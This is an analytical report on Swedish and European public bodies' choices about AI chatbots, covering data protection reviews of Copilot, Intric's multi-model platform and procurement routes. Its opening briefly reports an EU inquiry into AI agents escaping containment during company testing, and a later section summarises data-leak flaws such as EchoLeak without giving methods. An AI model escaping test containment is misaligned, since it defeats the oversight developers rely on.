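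By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month. It is unclear how far the act applies to such incidents, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers testing inside a company.

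None of the published accounts links the Swedish decision to the Commission's questions, although those questions became public shortly before the Government Offices blocked the same two companies' chatbots. InternetUA, which retells the Swedish broadcasters' reports, mentions neither the Commission nor a specific law. Euronews refers to "security concerns over data processing", a different issue from agents escaping a test.

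The inquiry would also be a poor explanation for the choice. It is about how OpenAI and Anthropic test their models, while Wettercrantz's notice is about what happens to text that officials enter. If doubts about OpenAI's testing had driven the choice, the Government Offices would have had reason to question Copilot too, because it runs mainly on OpenAI's models.

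## What public reviews of Copilot have found

The Government Offices keep their review of Copilot secret, but other public bodies have published theirs. These show what such a review examines and how much the outcomes can differ, though not what the Offices found or which settings they changed. The City of Gothenburg switched Copilot off while it investigated the risks, whereas two Danish agencies concluded that state authorities could lawfully use the paid version, within limits.

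Most of the published reviews are data protection impact assessments. In these, an authority describes how it plans to use personal data, checks whether the law allows it, rates the risks to the people whose data it handles, and chooses measures to reduce those risks. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

An impact assessment covers only part of what the Government Offices would have to consider. A leaked draft negotiating position, for example, could seriously harm Sweden even if it named nobody.

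### Gothenburg switches Copilot off

On 30 January 2025, Intraservice, the department that runs the City of Gothenburg's shared IT, began blocking city employees' access to Copilot, which had been available through the Microsoft 365 website and in the Edge browser. The block covered every city department and the municipal companies that get Microsoft 365 through Intraservice. Intraservice promised a quick investigation but gave no date for restoring access.

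Intraservice's main worry was that employees might enter sensitive information. Microsoft's data protection agreement covered what they typed, but Intraservice thought that processing it in Microsoft's cloud could still expose it. Many of the city's important systems run in a browser, so an employee with a client's record open in one part of the browser and an AI chat in another could end up sending information from the record to the chatbot's supplier. Intraservice also thought that functions Microsoft had added to Copilot made accidental misuse easier.

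Gothenburg closed Copilot even though it had an agreement with the supplier, the kind of agreement Wettercrantz found missing for ChatGPT and Claude. That decision is consistent with the Swedish notice, since an agreement can be necessary without being enough. It also helps explain why the Government Offices added their own safeguards.

The city's investigation produced a risk analysis, an opinion from its data protection officer and a legal assessment. The legal assessment found that the protection depended mainly on Microsoft's own terms. The city could hold Microsoft to its promises, but it relied on the company to keep them and not weaken them later.

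The GDPR requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer, who acts as an independent adviser. In Gothenburg, a unit within Intraservice does this job for the whole city. In May 2025 the unit reviewed its own department's risk analysis for Copilot Chat and judged it incomplete, partly because Intraservice had left out the city's weak control over subprocessors and over data transfers to countries outside the EU. The unit considered the questions far more complex than the analysis suggested. Because the problem with subprocessors also affected the rest of Microsoft 365, the unit urged Intraservice to add safeguards there immediately.

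By March 2026 Intraservice was offering Copilot Chat to Gothenburg's departments and companies. The data protection officer responded with a general recommendation to all of them. Göteborgs Stadsteater, the city's theatre company, attached it to its board papers in *Dataskyddsombudets kontrollplan 2026-2027* (2026). According to the recommendation, Gothenburg had asked Microsoft which subprocessors it used for the city's Microsoft 365 environment, including Copilot Chat. Microsoft could not provide that list and referred the city to its website, which lists every subprocessor it might use.

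The officer concluded that the city had to take account of all the subprocessors, including those in countries whose data protection the EU has not approved. Each department or company should therefore find out which data goes to which country and for what purpose, including data passed on to a subprocessor's own subprocessors. This is a lot to ask of a municipal theatre, and probably of most small public bodies. Departments and companies can start from the supplier's analysis, but the officer expects them to check it and fill the gaps.

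The officer advised every Gothenburg department and company against adding any new Microsoft 365 functions, including Copilot, until they had made the basic data protection assessments for their use of the platform. The city had never made these assessments, so it had no sound basis for adding a chatbot. According to Göteborgs Stadsteater's copy of the recommendation, the officer did not accept existing use of Microsoft 365 as an argument for extending it.

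In spring 2026, Gothenburg's IT department was offering Copilot while the city's data protection officer advised against extending the platform it runs on. The officer can't forbid anything, and each board decides for itself. An organisation that already uses Microsoft 365 can add Copilot with little technical work, but in Gothenburg the unanswered questions about the platform also applied to Copilot.

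### The Danish state's 245-page assessment

In September 2024, Denmark's Agency for Public Finance and Management (Økonomistyrelsen) and the state's shared IT provider, Statens It, completed an assessment of the ordinary Microsoft 365 programs, including Word, Outlook and Teams. They then built on it to assess the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot. The February 2026 version, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse*, runs to 245 pages.

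Statens It serves about 42,000 users, most of them across 24 ministerial areas. It runs one shared tenant for its customers and handles the data protection agreement with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary on their behalf. Each authority decides whether to use Copilot and remains responsible for the personal data its staff put into it.

The agencies did not assess Copilot for everything an authority might do with it. They studied three uses:

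- general internal work, such as summarising a report or drafting speaking notes or tender documents
- an internal support chat, where employees ask about things like holiday rules or bookkeeping
- casework, in which Copilot helps an official draft letters and decisions addressed to citizens

The assessment does not cover citizens using Copilot themselves, decisions made without human involvement, or profiling, which means using personal data to predict things like someone's health or performance at work. It also leaves out criminal cases, asylum cases, systematic work with health registers, many cases about vulnerable people, and parts of defence that involve national security. Authorities that want to use Copilot for any of these must make a further assessment.

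The agencies also left out functions that Microsoft had released only as previews, and the connectors that let Copilot read an authority's separate case management system. Those connectors matter because Danish authorities often keep their case files outside Microsoft 365. An authority that read only the conclusion could easily think the state had approved more than it did.

Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It identified eleven risks and rated each by how likely it was and how badly it could affect people. The table shows how four of the ratings changed once the agencies took the planned measures into account.

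| Risk | Before measures | After measures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve Copilot's draft decisions without really checking them | High for casework | Medium |
| Microsoft unlawfully uses personal data to train models | Low for internal work; medium for the other two uses | The same |
| Staff use Copilot for profiling | High for the support chat and casework | Low for the support chat; medium for casework |
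| Microsoft changes terms or functions to people's disadvantage | Medium for internal work; high for the other two uses | Low for internal work; medium for the other two uses |

The measures usually make harm less likely but not less serious. Training caseworkers, for example, doesn't reduce the damage done by a wrong decision on a citizen's case, so the first risk fell only to medium.

The agencies found nothing more they could do to prevent Microsoft from training on the data. Microsoft's contract forbids such training, the agencies had no sign that it was happening anyway, and they accepted the remaining risk. Gothenburg's lawyers had also concluded that protection depended on Microsoft's terms, but Danish officials were more willing to rely on those terms.

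These ratings are judgements, and some look a little odd. The agencies described profiling in the support chat as fairly unlikely and not very serious, yet rated the risk high before measures to reduce it. The exact difference between medium and high therefore means little.

The agencies rated the overall remaining risk as low to medium and concluded that authorities did not have to consult the Danish data protection authority. This assessment holds only if each authority takes measures such as limiting access to personal data, setting deletion rules, assessing its browser, consulting its own data protection officer, providing training and carrying out spot checks. The data protection officer who reviewed the assessment named its dependence on such organisational measures as a central concern.

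The assessment also goes out of date quickly, because the agencies worked from Microsoft's terms as they stood on 27 September 2025. Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor the following January and introduced flex routing in April, so a Danish authority could not rely on those terms alone to assess either change.

Much of the work at Sweden's Government Offices resembles the first Danish use, internal drafting and summarising, which has the lowest harm ratings in the table. Those ratings are only partly reassuring because the agencies were assessing harm to individuals, and a draft budget often exposes the state to more harm than anyone named in it.

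### How the Dutch ratings changed

The advice to Dutch universities about Copilot changed considerably in less than a year. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, advised its members not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot for the time being, after an assessment by the consultancy Privacy Company found four high risks. These concerned inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and, above all, Microsoft's lack of openness about the data it collected on people's use of the tool.

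SURF kept negotiating with Microsoft, which explained more of its data collection and made changes. In September 2025 SURF lowered its risk ratings, leaving no high risks and two medium ones: Copilot could give wrong information about people, and Microsoft kept some data about Copilot's use for 18 months. SURF withdrew its general advice against Copilot and told institutions to be cautious and decide for themselves where to use it.

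Dutch universities got a better result partly because a large joint buyer had spent months pressing Microsoft on specific points. If no buyer has done the same for ChatGPT or Claude, a verdict on either service may reflect the lack of negotiation as much as the service itself.

### Common risks and recommended safeguards

Several problems recur across the reviews. Most of the remedies are settings or internal rules, and the Government Offices may have tightened safeguards of this kind.

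The first problem is that the paid Copilot can access folders that somebody shared too widely years ago. A personnel file in such a folder used to be fairly safe because nobody knew it was there, but now a colleague could come across it by asking Copilot an innocent question about staffing.

The remedy is to clean up permissions before switching Copilot on. The Norwegian data protection authority worked on this with the university NTNU, and their final report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024) ("Copilot with privacy glasses on"), lists "order in one's own house" among its topics. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It likewise tell authorities to give access only to people who need the information for their work. Authorities should also decide whether to keep some material away from Copilot altogether, such as documents with a particular sensitivity label or selected SharePoint content.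 These precautions matter much less for Copilot Chat.

Wrong answers about people are harder to fix with a setting. Copilot might confuse two employees with the same name or leave out a document that supports a citizen's claim. Such an omission is hard to spot because everything in the draft can still be correct. The Danish agencies therefore expect caseworkers to check for missing material as well as what Copilot wrote, and to check the legal reasoning from start to finish.

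Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It want authorities to record how often caseworkers change Copilot's draft decisions, because caseworkers who almost never change them may have stopped checking. The two agencies also want authorities to sample finished cases, for example by asking experienced colleagues to review a fixed share of them. An authority could also ask selected employees to show Copilot's drafts and explain what they changed. Doing all of this thoroughly could use up much of the time an authority had hoped to save.

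Another concern is diagnostic data, the records Microsoft keeps about how its software runs and how people use it. They can show which functions an employee used and when, even if they don't contain the text of a memo. The Dutch assessors worried that someone could link even coded records to individuals, particularly if Microsoft kept them for a long time. Administrators can reduce optional diagnostic data to the lowest level but can't shorten Microsoft's 18-month retention period, so SURF had to raise this with the company.

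Employees can also send Microsoft data deliberately by giving feedback on Copilot's answers. Microsoft uses this feedback to improve the product. The feedback feature is on by default, but the Danish agencies based their assessment on a standard configuration with it switched off.

The Danish and Swedish reviewers agree on the facts about web search but differ on how much to trust employees. Gothenburg's officer pointed out that nothing technical prevents personal data from ending up in a Bing query. A department should therefore turn Bing search off if it has no legal basis for giving such data to Microsoft as a controller.

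Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It thought such a disclosure fairly unlikely because Copilot shortens the prompts and does not send whole files, and because public employees generally know not to type personal data into a search engine. The first argument is sound, but the second looks optimistic given what the Swedish Transport Administration found among its own staff. People may also be less careful in a chat at work than in a public search engine, because the chat looks internal. Turning off web search avoids this risk, but the answers may then be out of date.

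The last recurring problem is new functions. In autumn 2025 Gothenburg's data protection officer learned that Copilot Chat would appear directly inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other programs from January 2026. As far as the officer knew, this had not happened in the city by March. Some departments had said they would use Copilot Chat without any personal data. This is harder to ensure when the chat can be opened beside an email than when it is in a separate window, so Göteborgs Stadsteater's copy of the recommendation says these departments should check whether their safeguards will still be enough.

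The Danish agencies noticed that Microsoft's terms and documentation were changing while they were writing. Under the data protection agreement, the terms for an existing product stay fixed during a subscription, but new functions can bring new terms. If the new terms are materially worse, Microsoft must let the customer decline the function and keep the ones it already has, but the customer has to notice the change to benefit from this.

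Danish authorities are to keep a yearly schedule for checking Microsoft's terms and functions, with a named person or unit responsible. The agencies also suggest a plan to stop using Copilot if it becomes unlawful. They consider this realistic because Copilot is only a support tool, and an authority could still do its job without it, though casework would take longer.

### Security flaws in 2025 and 2026

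An impact assessment mostly assumes that the product works as described. Copilot has not always done so.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it called EchoLeak. An outsider could have used it to get internal information without any employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install an update, and it said no customers had been affected.

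Two months later, the security specialist Zack Korman reported that Copilot could sometimes summarise a file without recording the access in the audit log. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025. The flaw didn't give anyone access to new files, but it made the audit log, one of Copilot's main advantages for an employer, less reliable. If a draft bill had leaked before the fix, administrators could have wrongly cleared the person responsible because the log didn't show that person's access to the file.

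In January 2026 a programming error caused Copilot Chat to summarise some emails with confidentiality labels, even where the organisation had set rules to prevent it. The error affected messages in users' own sent and draft folders. Microsoft began rolling out a correction in February and said that nobody had seen information they weren't already allowed to see. That limits the harm considerably, but for organisations that used labels to keep certain text out of the AI tool altogether, the safeguard still failed without any mistake by their administrators.

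The security company Varonis described another flaw the same month, in the consumer version of Copilot. The flaw did not affect the paid version for organisations, and Microsoft fixed it. An authority that reads about a "Copilot flaw" has to check which version is meant to know whether it concerns its staff.

These cases don't show that Copilot is less secure than ChatGPT or Claude. In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already fixed, that could have exposed a user's email to an outsider if the user had connected their email account to ChatGPT. AI tools that read messages from strangers and have access to private files share this weakness, whoever makes them. An authority can reduce the risk by connecting the tool to fewer sources.

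### Are there similar reviews of ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude?

Public reviews of ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude's business plans on the scale of the Danish one are hard to find. The Danish state has separately assessed Azure OpenAI Service, but Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in that service, so the assessment is of little use for judging OpenAI as a supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic give their customers audit reports, which can show that the supplier follows its security procedures but not whether a Swedish ministry may lawfully use the service to draft a particular memo.

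The lack of published reviews of ChatGPT and Claude is not evidence that they are unsafe. Public bodies have had a stronger reason to examine Copilot, because so many of them already use Microsoft 365 and Microsoft keeps adding Copilot functions to it. They can also share the work, as Danish authorities do by starting with a common assessment and adding their own details.

Assessing an AI tool from scratch takes a lot of work. *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (Yacomine, 2024), a draft that appears to come from the British data protection regulator, covered only Copilot and was already 169 pages long in version 0.1.

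An authority assessing ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude could still reuse much of the Danish work. Eight of the eleven risks concern how an organisation and its employees use AI, including unclear responsibility, wrong answers, bias and poor checking. These would be much the same with any capable chatbot. The other three (training on customers' data, changing terms and web search) depend on the supplier, so the authority would need to analyse them afresh, along with subprocessors and data transfers abroad.

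Copilot's longer record of public reviews gives a cautious authority a practical reason to prefer it. The authority can read what others have found, copy their settings and cite their conclusions if anyone questions its decision. It is not known whether the Government Offices used any of these reviews.

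## How staff still reach GPT and Claude models through Intric

The Government Offices block the ChatGPT and Claude websites but let some staff use GPT and Claude models through Intric. This exception is the best public evidence that the Offices objected to the services rather than the models. The two routes differ in who has a contract with the Offices, who controls the accounts and who can check the logs.

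The exception may not cover every kind of information. For example, the Offices might allow Claude for published reports but forbid it for budget drafts. It is also not public which GPT and Claude versions staff can choose.

### The Offices' own assistants since 2023

The Offices started experimenting with AI assistants in spring 2023. Each assistant is a set of instructions and documents that the platform combines with a user's question and sends to a language model. For example, an official could load ten years of an agency's annual reports into an assistant and ask about staffing.

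The fullest account of this work is ZenML's *Scaling AI Assistants Across Swedish Government Offices Through Rapid Experimentation* (2025). ZenML sells software for running AI systems, and its summary seems to draw on a conversation with two officials, Peter Nordström, who headed the innovation unit, and Magnus Enell, a change manager. The summary is not an evaluation by the Offices, and it has at least one error, listing Google's Gemini among the open-source models hosted in Sweden when the officials probably meant Gemma, Google's family of open models.

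The Offices had built more than 30 assistants, according to ZenML. The most ambitious one helps the department that oversees some 40 state-owned companies, including the energy company Vattenfall and the postal group PostNord. Analysts there used to spend 24 weeks on each round of reading the companies' reports, taking notes and writing up their findings on matters such as efficiency and human rights. A data specialist in the department then loaded the reports into an assistant and wrote six and a half pages of questions for it to answer. The analysis now reportedly takes six weeks and is of higher quality.

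The figures of 24 and six weeks seem to come from the people running the project, and ZenML does not explain how they measured them. They could be working time or elapsed time. It is also unclear how many analysts took part, or whether the six weeks include checking the answers. A large saving is plausible, because language models are well suited to searching long reports for answers to a fixed list of questions. But the fourfold gain is best treated as the team's own estimate.

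A smaller project had a better test. About 6,000 people call the Offices each year with questions and concerns, and staff sorted the calls by theme at the end of the year. One team sorted them both by hand and with an assistant, got the same results, and decided to stop sorting by hand. But the team was judging its own work, and without new manual results to compare with, it might not notice if the platform switched to a model that sorted the calls badly. The innovation unit was trying to develop checks that would still work after such a switch.

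Staff also wanted help with work they could barely do without it. Two people had to go through an expected 25,000 pages of comments from 250 organisations on a proposal for new environmental permit rules. ZenML reports no result for that project.

When GPT-4's performance declined, the innovation unit suggested that users try Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models. Many did, and the Offices learned only from the next invoice that Opus cost ten times as much for the same amount of text. The Offices were therefore paying for both companies' models, and moving staff from one to the other, well before they blocked the ChatGPT and Claude websites.

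### The contract of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, Intric (2026) announced that it had won a contract to supply its platform to the Government Offices. Employees can use the platform to build and run assistants on the Offices' own data. The contract covers both a cloud service and an installation on the Offices' own servers.

The contract runs for one year and the parties can extend it for another, according to IT-Branschen's *Intric Wins Procurement with the Government Offices for Suverän AI Platform*. Neither account gives the price, the number of users, the competing bidders or the requirements bidders had to meet. It is therefore unknown whether the Offices asked for access to GPT and Claude models or got it because Intric offers it.

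Intric calls this the first procurement of its platform within the Offices, but officials were already using Intric when ZenML described their work in 2025. The Offices may have run the early trials under a smaller or temporary arrangement and held a full competition only in 2026. The terms of any earlier arrangement are not public.

Ekot's report that the Offices developed the platform themselves, relayed by Dagens PS and Dolejš, is harder to reconcile with the contract. IT-Branschen counts about 80 municipalities, authorities and other organisations that use Intric's platform. Under Intric's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), customers buy access to a service the company provides, so the Offices can't have developed it in the usual sense of the word.

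Ekot or its source most likely confused the platform with the assistants built on it. In AIAW Podcast's *Navigating AI in Public Sector*, Intric's chief executive, David Wallén, describes a "model agnostic platform", which works with models from different companies and lets customers build their own assistants. The Offices did build assistants, and they may also have added something of their own around the platform, but the innovation unit tried to avoid that. ZenML reports that the unit several times considered developing a missing function, but Intric then added it to the standard product within weeks.

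The Offices bought the software rather than writing it themselves, so they evidently accepted a contract with an outside company as enough protection for text sent to GPT and Claude, at least for some uses.

### How Intric handles a question

Intric's *Security & Compliance* describes single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their work account, and role-based permissions. An administrator can therefore limit an assistant to one unit of a ministry. For example, only the official's unit at the Ministry of Finance might have access to a Claude assistant for comparing staffing costs in an agency's last five annual reports.

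Once someone has loaded the reports, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This lets the platform find passages about "personnel expenses" even if the question mentions "staffing costs". For each question, the platform sends the question, the relevant passages and the assistant's instructions to the chosen language model. Some assistants can also query outside databases, including those of Statistics Sweden. Before doing so, they draw up a research plan, which the user can change.

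Unlike the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot, an Intric assistant works with sources that somebody has chosen for it, so a forgotten personnel file is less likely to turn up in an answer. But someone has to keep each assistant's documents up to date, and the Offices planned to give this job to named "AI editors".

The customer also decides which models may handle which information. As Intric's *Model Classification* explains, an administrator gives each model a security class. A powerful model that runs in the United States, such as GPT-4o, might get the class "Open", while one that runs in Sweden or elsewhere in the EU could get "Sensitive" or "Confidential". A model with a higher class can also be used for less sensitive work, but a model classed as open cannot move up. (These are labels in Intric's software. They do not correspond to the four classes in the Protective Security Act.)

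Embedding models need a class too. They process the text of the documents that staff load, before anyone asks a question. An authority that chose a language model in Sweden but an embedding model in another country could send whole documents abroad without meaning to.

The classes depend on the judgement of the people who use them. An official who pastes a paragraph from a secret draft into a space meant for open information could still send it to an American model. The Offices have not published their own classes or said which models they allow for what.

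Intric logs all activity on the platform so that customers can audit it. Officials were unsure whether Swedish law makes conversation logs and the assistants' instructions public documents.

### The claim of independence from foreign clouds

Staff can use Intric to reach Claude, which normally runs in American companies' data centres, although Intric says its platform runs on Swedish infrastructure "without dependence on foreign cloud services". Intric's *DPA Template*, its model for a data processing agreement, lists Anthropic in San Francisco as a subprocessor for "language models running in the USA". Anthropic may receive what users type, the files they attach and material from the assistant's document collection.

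Intric's claim therefore holds for the platform itself but not for every model a customer can choose. In the cloud version, the software and the customer's database run on servers at Glesys, a Swedish hosting company. The on-premises version runs on the customer's own servers and, according to Intric's *Deployment Options*, contacts outside services only if the customer opens its firewall to them. Intric's *Technical and Organizational Measures* adds that customers with this version can run language models locally as well. The main combinations look like this:

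| Version of Intric | Model | Where the documents and chats are stored | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Swedish-hosted open model | Glesys, Sweden | Sweden |
| Cloud | Claude, directly from Anthropic | Glesys, Sweden | United States |
| On-premises | Local open model | The customer's own servers | The customer's own servers |
| On-premises | Claude, directly from Anthropic | The customer's own servers | United States, if the customer opens its firewall |

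On an earlier version of its website, Intric said customers could choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic "for optimal performance", or open models such as Meta's Llama to keep data in the location they preferred. Intric also advertises that it "keeps your data within European borders", which can't be true of a question sent to Anthropic in the United States.

According to the template, Anthropic deletes the question and answer as soon as it has returned the answer to Intric, and the EU's standard contractual clauses cover the transferred data. Immediate deletion might not apply to Fable and Mythos, given Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for those models.

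The Offices may have agreed to terms that differ from the template. For example, they could ask for Claude from a European region of Amazon's cloud. The list also includes Microsoft's Irish company, perhaps as a supplier of OpenAI's models. In either case, an American group would still run the model. If the Offices follow the template, their staff's questions to Claude go to the United States, and the Offices accept this for at least some information. It would then be hard to argue that they blocked the Claude website because of where Anthropic processes text.

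The Offices have an agreement with Intric, and Intric has one with Anthropic, its subprocessor. Microsoft uses the same arrangement for Claude in Copilot. These linked agreements address the missing agreement that Wettercrantz complained of in the notice, even though the Offices may never have signed anything with Anthropic. Intric also typically uses standard data processing agreements drawn up by public bodies, so an authority may not have to start from Intric's own form.

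Wallén, speaking for the supplier, describes the Offices' motives for the contract in grander terms. He says in the announcement that they hold information that does not belong in systems where "anyone other than the Swedish state has technical or legal control". Taken literally, this standard would rule out Copilot, Claude and Intric's own cloud service, which two private companies run. An on-premises installation with a local model would come closest to meeting it. But the Offices have approved Copilot and bought Intric's cloud service along with the on-premises version, so the standard can at most describe how they treat their most sensitive material.

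It is not known whether the Offices had an on-premises installation running by October. At the time of ZenML's account, they had chosen the cloud, partly because they lacked people who could manage the specialised processors that language models need. The new contract lets them move to an on-premises installation, but they would still have to find the staff and equipment.

### Who can use it

According to TT, the exception covers only some staff. Dolejš and Intric's announcement both refer to employees in general, but TT's version fits better with how the Offices had given out access before.

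ZenML reports that heads of unit nominated people they thought would make good use of an assistant. The innovation unit then chose among them, considering how feasible each idea was and whether someone else was already working on it. Those it chose got a licence and training. Nordström and Enell started with 30 to 40 interested officials, divided the group between them, and contacted the officials every week.

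The group may well have grown since, but the current number of users is not public. The group would have to grow a great deal to cover all the Offices' staff, which Intric puts at about 5,100 and ZenML at about 6,500, though ZenML's figure apparently includes the embassies.

If the Offices still hand out licences this way, two officials in the same ministry with equally sensitive work could have different tools. One could use Claude through Intric to ask about an agency's annual reports, while the other would have to use Copilot. The limit on licences may have more to do with money and training than with security. Licences were scarce in the early trials, and the Offices were considering making small, cheap models the default and charging departments that wanted more expensive ones.

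## What the choice means for AI suppliers selling to European governments

OpenAI and Anthropic still have some business at the Government Offices after the October block, because Copilot runs mainly on OpenAI's models and some staff use both companies' models through Intric. The two companies lost their direct connection to officials, many of whom had probably been using private accounts that earned the companies little or nothing. How a supplier's model reaches the customer determines who signs the contract, who gets paid and who has to pass the security review.

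### Four routes to a government customer

A government can buy a chatbot from the company that makes the model, get the model inside a larger supplier's product, use a platform that offers several models, or run an open-weight model itself. An open-weight model is a trained model that anyone can download.

| Route | Who signs with the government | Who gets paid | Who controls the data | What the government must check |
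|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct business contract | The model company | The model company | The government, through the model company's settings | The model company, its subprocessors and its data transfers |
| Inside a large supplier's product | The large supplier | The large supplier, which settles with the model company privately | The government, through the large supplier's settings | New functions, settings and subprocessors |
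| Platform with several models | The platform company | The platform company, and model companies according to use | The government, but its text goes on to the model it picks | The platform and each model company behind it |
| Open-weight model on its own machines | Nobody, or a company that installs and supports the model | Sellers of hardware and support; often not the developer | The government alone | The licence, the source of the files and its own security |

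The British Ministry of Justice bought ChatGPT Enterprise directly from OpenAI, which announced in October 2025 that the ministry would give it to 2,500 staff. In a deal like this, OpenAI keeps the whole fee and hears from the customer when something doesn't work. But it has to get through each government's purchasing rules and security review by itself.

A model company that sells through Microsoft avoids most of that work, since the customer's agreement with Microsoft covers the model. But Microsoft sets the price and can switch to another company's model. Officials who like Copilot's summaries may never learn which company's model produced them.

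In September 2025, the German software company SAP announced that its subsidiary Delos Cloud would offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies from 2026, in German data centres that use Microsoft's Azure technology. The public bodies would contract with a German company, although the model and much of the software underneath it would be American.

Platforms such as Intric make it easy to change models. When officials at the Government Offices moved from GPT-4 to Claude Opus, Anthropic gained paid use and OpenAI lost it, apparently without a new tender. Model companies can therefore win or lose work quickly on these platforms, while the platform company earns its fee whichever model staff choose.

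Open-weight models give a government the most control but also require the most work. In one example from Regeringskansliet's *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, the action plan for Sweden's AI strategy, the government asked the National Library to prepare for wider public-sector use of the library's own language models and to examine the costs and copyright questions. The library's final report was due by 1 June 2026.

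The library made one of its models, KB-Whisper, by training OpenAI's open Whisper model further on Swedish recordings. KB-Whisper turns Swedish speech into text, and an authority can run it on its own computers without sending OpenAI any recordings or paying it anything. OpenAI has also released open-weight language models, called gpt-oss, so a ministry could run a chatbot on an OpenAI model without connecting to OpenAI. The ministry would need suitable processors and staff to run the model, and it would have to do without OpenAI's strongest models, whose weights the company has not released.

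### What suppliers offer and what governments have signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, all sell to European public bodies. The table lists one recent agreement for each.

| Supplier | What a government can buy | Recent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise, with storage in Europe and, for eligible customers, processing there too | British Ministry of Justice, 2,500 staff (October 2025) |
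| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise, or Claude in a European region of Amazon's or Google's cloud | British technology ministry, an assistant for the public website GOV.UK, starting with job seekers (January 2026) |
| Microsoft | Copilot, and office software that runs on the customer's own servers | Reported agreement with the Swedish government, scope unknown |
| Google | Gemini in Google's cloud, or on servers with no connection to the internet | BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, for a closed-off cloud (May 2025) |
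| Mistral | A chat assistant and models that customers can run on their own servers | French armed forces ministry, access to models for the forces and related public bodies (December 2025) |

These agreements cover different things. The British ministry bought a finished chatbot for its staff, while BWI bought a cloud on which the armed forces can run many kinds of software. Anthropic's work on GOV.UK is for the public, so a buyer can learn little from it about whether officials should put draft laws into Claude.

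Counting announcements is a poor way to tell which suppliers are winning the market, because some announcements involve no purchase. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, but these are statements of intent that don't oblige it to buy anything. In November 2025, France, Germany, SAP and Mistral announced that they aimed to sign a binding framework agreement on AI for public administration by mid-2026.

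AI suppliers can also enter the public sector through schools. Estonia arranged for pupils in upper secondary schools to get ChatGPT Edu from autumn 2025, and Greece agreed with OpenAI on a smaller trial. Pupils who get used to one chatbot may want it later at work, but a school's approval, like KTH's, is weak evidence for a ministry.

Mistral is the only one of the five with its headquarters in the EU, so an American court has much less power over it. In February 2026 it said it would invest €1.2 billion in AI computing at a data centre in Borlänge, Sweden, due to open in 2027. A Swedish authority might then be able to use a European company's model hosted in Sweden. The authority would still have to check that it wasn't buying from an American supplier, because Mistral also sells its models through American cloud companies.

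### What other public bodies have chosen

The European Commission built its own AI platform. GPT@EC, the chatbot it gave its staff in 2024, grew out of GPT@JRC, an earlier tool from the Commission's research centre. GPT@JRC offered open models on the centre's own computers alongside OpenAI's models in a European cloud. Staff can choose between models, and the Commission decides what the interface stores and which information each model may handle. Few national authorities could afford to build such a platform, so most would have to buy one from a company such as Intric.

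The European Commission uses Microsoft 365 for ordinary office work. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, found that this use broke data protection rules. Fixing the problems took more than a year, even though the Commission is a very large customer and already had an agreement with Microsoft. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft had tightened the contract and limited data transfers.

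The European Parliament's choice in February 2026 resembles the Swedish one more closely. Its IT department switched off built-in AI features, such as writing and summarising assistants, on the phones and tablets it issues to members and staff. The department said that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself, and that it did not yet know how much data reached the suppliers. Ordinary apps such as email and calendars kept working.

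The Parliament also uses Claude through Amazon to search its archives, so it has no general objection to American models. It chose that tool and knew where the documents went, whereas the AI features came with the devices and nobody at the Parliament had assessed them. A supplier that adds AI to an existing product reaches customers quickly but risks having a cautious administrator switch everything off, as Gothenburg did with Copilot.

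Norway's authorities had still given Digi no clear answer about their own employees when Jørgenrud wrote about the Swedish block on 6 November.

Some public bodies are leaving Microsoft's products, so Copilot can't reach them through software they already use, as it did at the Government Offices. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving its administration's more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. It is also replacing Word and Excel with LibreOffice, a free office package. It expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million for the change.

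Denmark's digital ministry announced in June 2025 that it would move its staff to LibreOffice, though two other Danish agencies were preparing their 245-page assessment of Copilot at around the same time. Later that year, the International Criminal Court in The Hague chose openDesk, an office package from a company owned by the German state, after American sanctions on its officials raised fears that the court could lose access to Microsoft's services.

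An authority that leaves Microsoft 365 can no longer use the paid Copilot on its documents, so it has to look for another AI tool. Mistral, Intric and sellers of open-source software are the most likely to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain less, because a government that leaves Microsoft for fear of American sanctions or court orders has the same reason to avoid them.

### The EU's proposed sovereignty levels

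EU law may soon affect these choices more directly. The *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would set common requirements for the cloud services that public bodies buy. The Commission argues that Europe depends too heavily on a few foreign suppliers. By its figures, three non-EU companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while European suppliers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

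The proposal defines digital sovereignty more broadly than data protection. The Commission wants to limit both foreign governments' access to data and the risk that a decision abroad could stop a service. An EU-US data transfer agreement, such as the Data Privacy Framework, does not address the risk of a service being stopped.

Each member state would have to assess which parts of its public sector need which level of protection. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the Commission would issue guidance and keep a central register of approved services, but leave the assessment to national governments. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the four proposed levels. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, by Zuzanna Warso of the think tank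 Open Future and Kristina Irion (2026), examines how much room the levels leave for American companies.

| Level | Main requirement | Could an American supplier qualify? |
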